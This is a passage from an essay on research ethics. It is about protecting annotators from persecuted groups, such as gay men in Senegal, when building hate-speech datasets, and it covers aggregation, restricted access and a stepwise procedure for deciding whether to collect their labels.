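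Researchers can do some of the research that supporters of publication want without knowing annotators' backgrounds. They need backgrounds to compare groups, but the comparison is useful only if the groups are large enough. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out every group with fewer than 50 annotators, including two Middle Eastern annotators and one non-binary annotator. Publishing the background of a lone non-binary annotator puts that person at risk, and researchers can conclude almost nothing from it.

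When publishing labels from members of a persecuted group, a dataset builder can keep annotator codes separate from group membership. For research on individual annotators, the builder can publish labels with annotator codes from a mixed pool of members and non-members, without giving anyone's background. For research on the group, the builder can publish separate totals for members and non-members on each post, such as "two of three members and none of three non-members called this hateful", without codes that link annotators across posts. These totals are enough to train a model on members' labels. The builder shouldn't publish both forms for the same posts, because comparing them could reveal which codes belong to members. If every annotator is a member, neither form hides their membership, and merged labels are safer.

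Dataset builders can restrict access to sensitive data rather than publish or withhold everything. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, published 3,405 examples of queer slang but share another 121, which were more open to misuse, only on request. A builder could do the same with annotator-level labels. This prevents casual searching, but a court order or a dishonest applicant can still expose the data. Restricted access is therefore better suited to data whose exposure would be embarrassing than to data whose exposure could lead to arrest.

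### Deciding whether to collect

A builder can work through the options in order of risk and stop as soon as the labels are good enough:

1. State which decisions members' judgements would change. If local non-members can already recognise the attacks that matter, there is no reason to involve members.
2. Look for what members have already published. Veloso and colleagues found their slang terms in existing glossaries, so nobody had to disclose anything new.
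3. Ask an organisation that the group trusts to collect advice for the guidelines, without a list of names. Also ask whether it would advise its own members to label posts. If it wouldn't, don't recruit members in the country.
4. If the guidelines leave important posts unclear, ask members abroad, or members at home who are already public about their identity and understand the added risk.
5. Recruit hidden members in the country only if the pool is mixed, nobody has to create a record that links a name to the group, and the annotators could recover from the worst plausible leak. Prison and violence fail this last condition.
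6. Before recruiting anyone, decide what to publish and when to delete the rest. The questions in *CrowdWorkSheets* are useful at this point, especially whether annotators will know the risks before they start and whether the builder will limit how others use the data.
7. If no safe option remains, don't collect the judgements. State in the documentation that no members took part, and advise users to have people review posts about the group instead of letting a model delete them.

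The Senegalese project would probably stop at the fourth step. Gay men living in Senegal could advise on the guidelines through the charity if it considered this safe, but they would not label posts for the university. Senegalese men abroad could label a few hundred.
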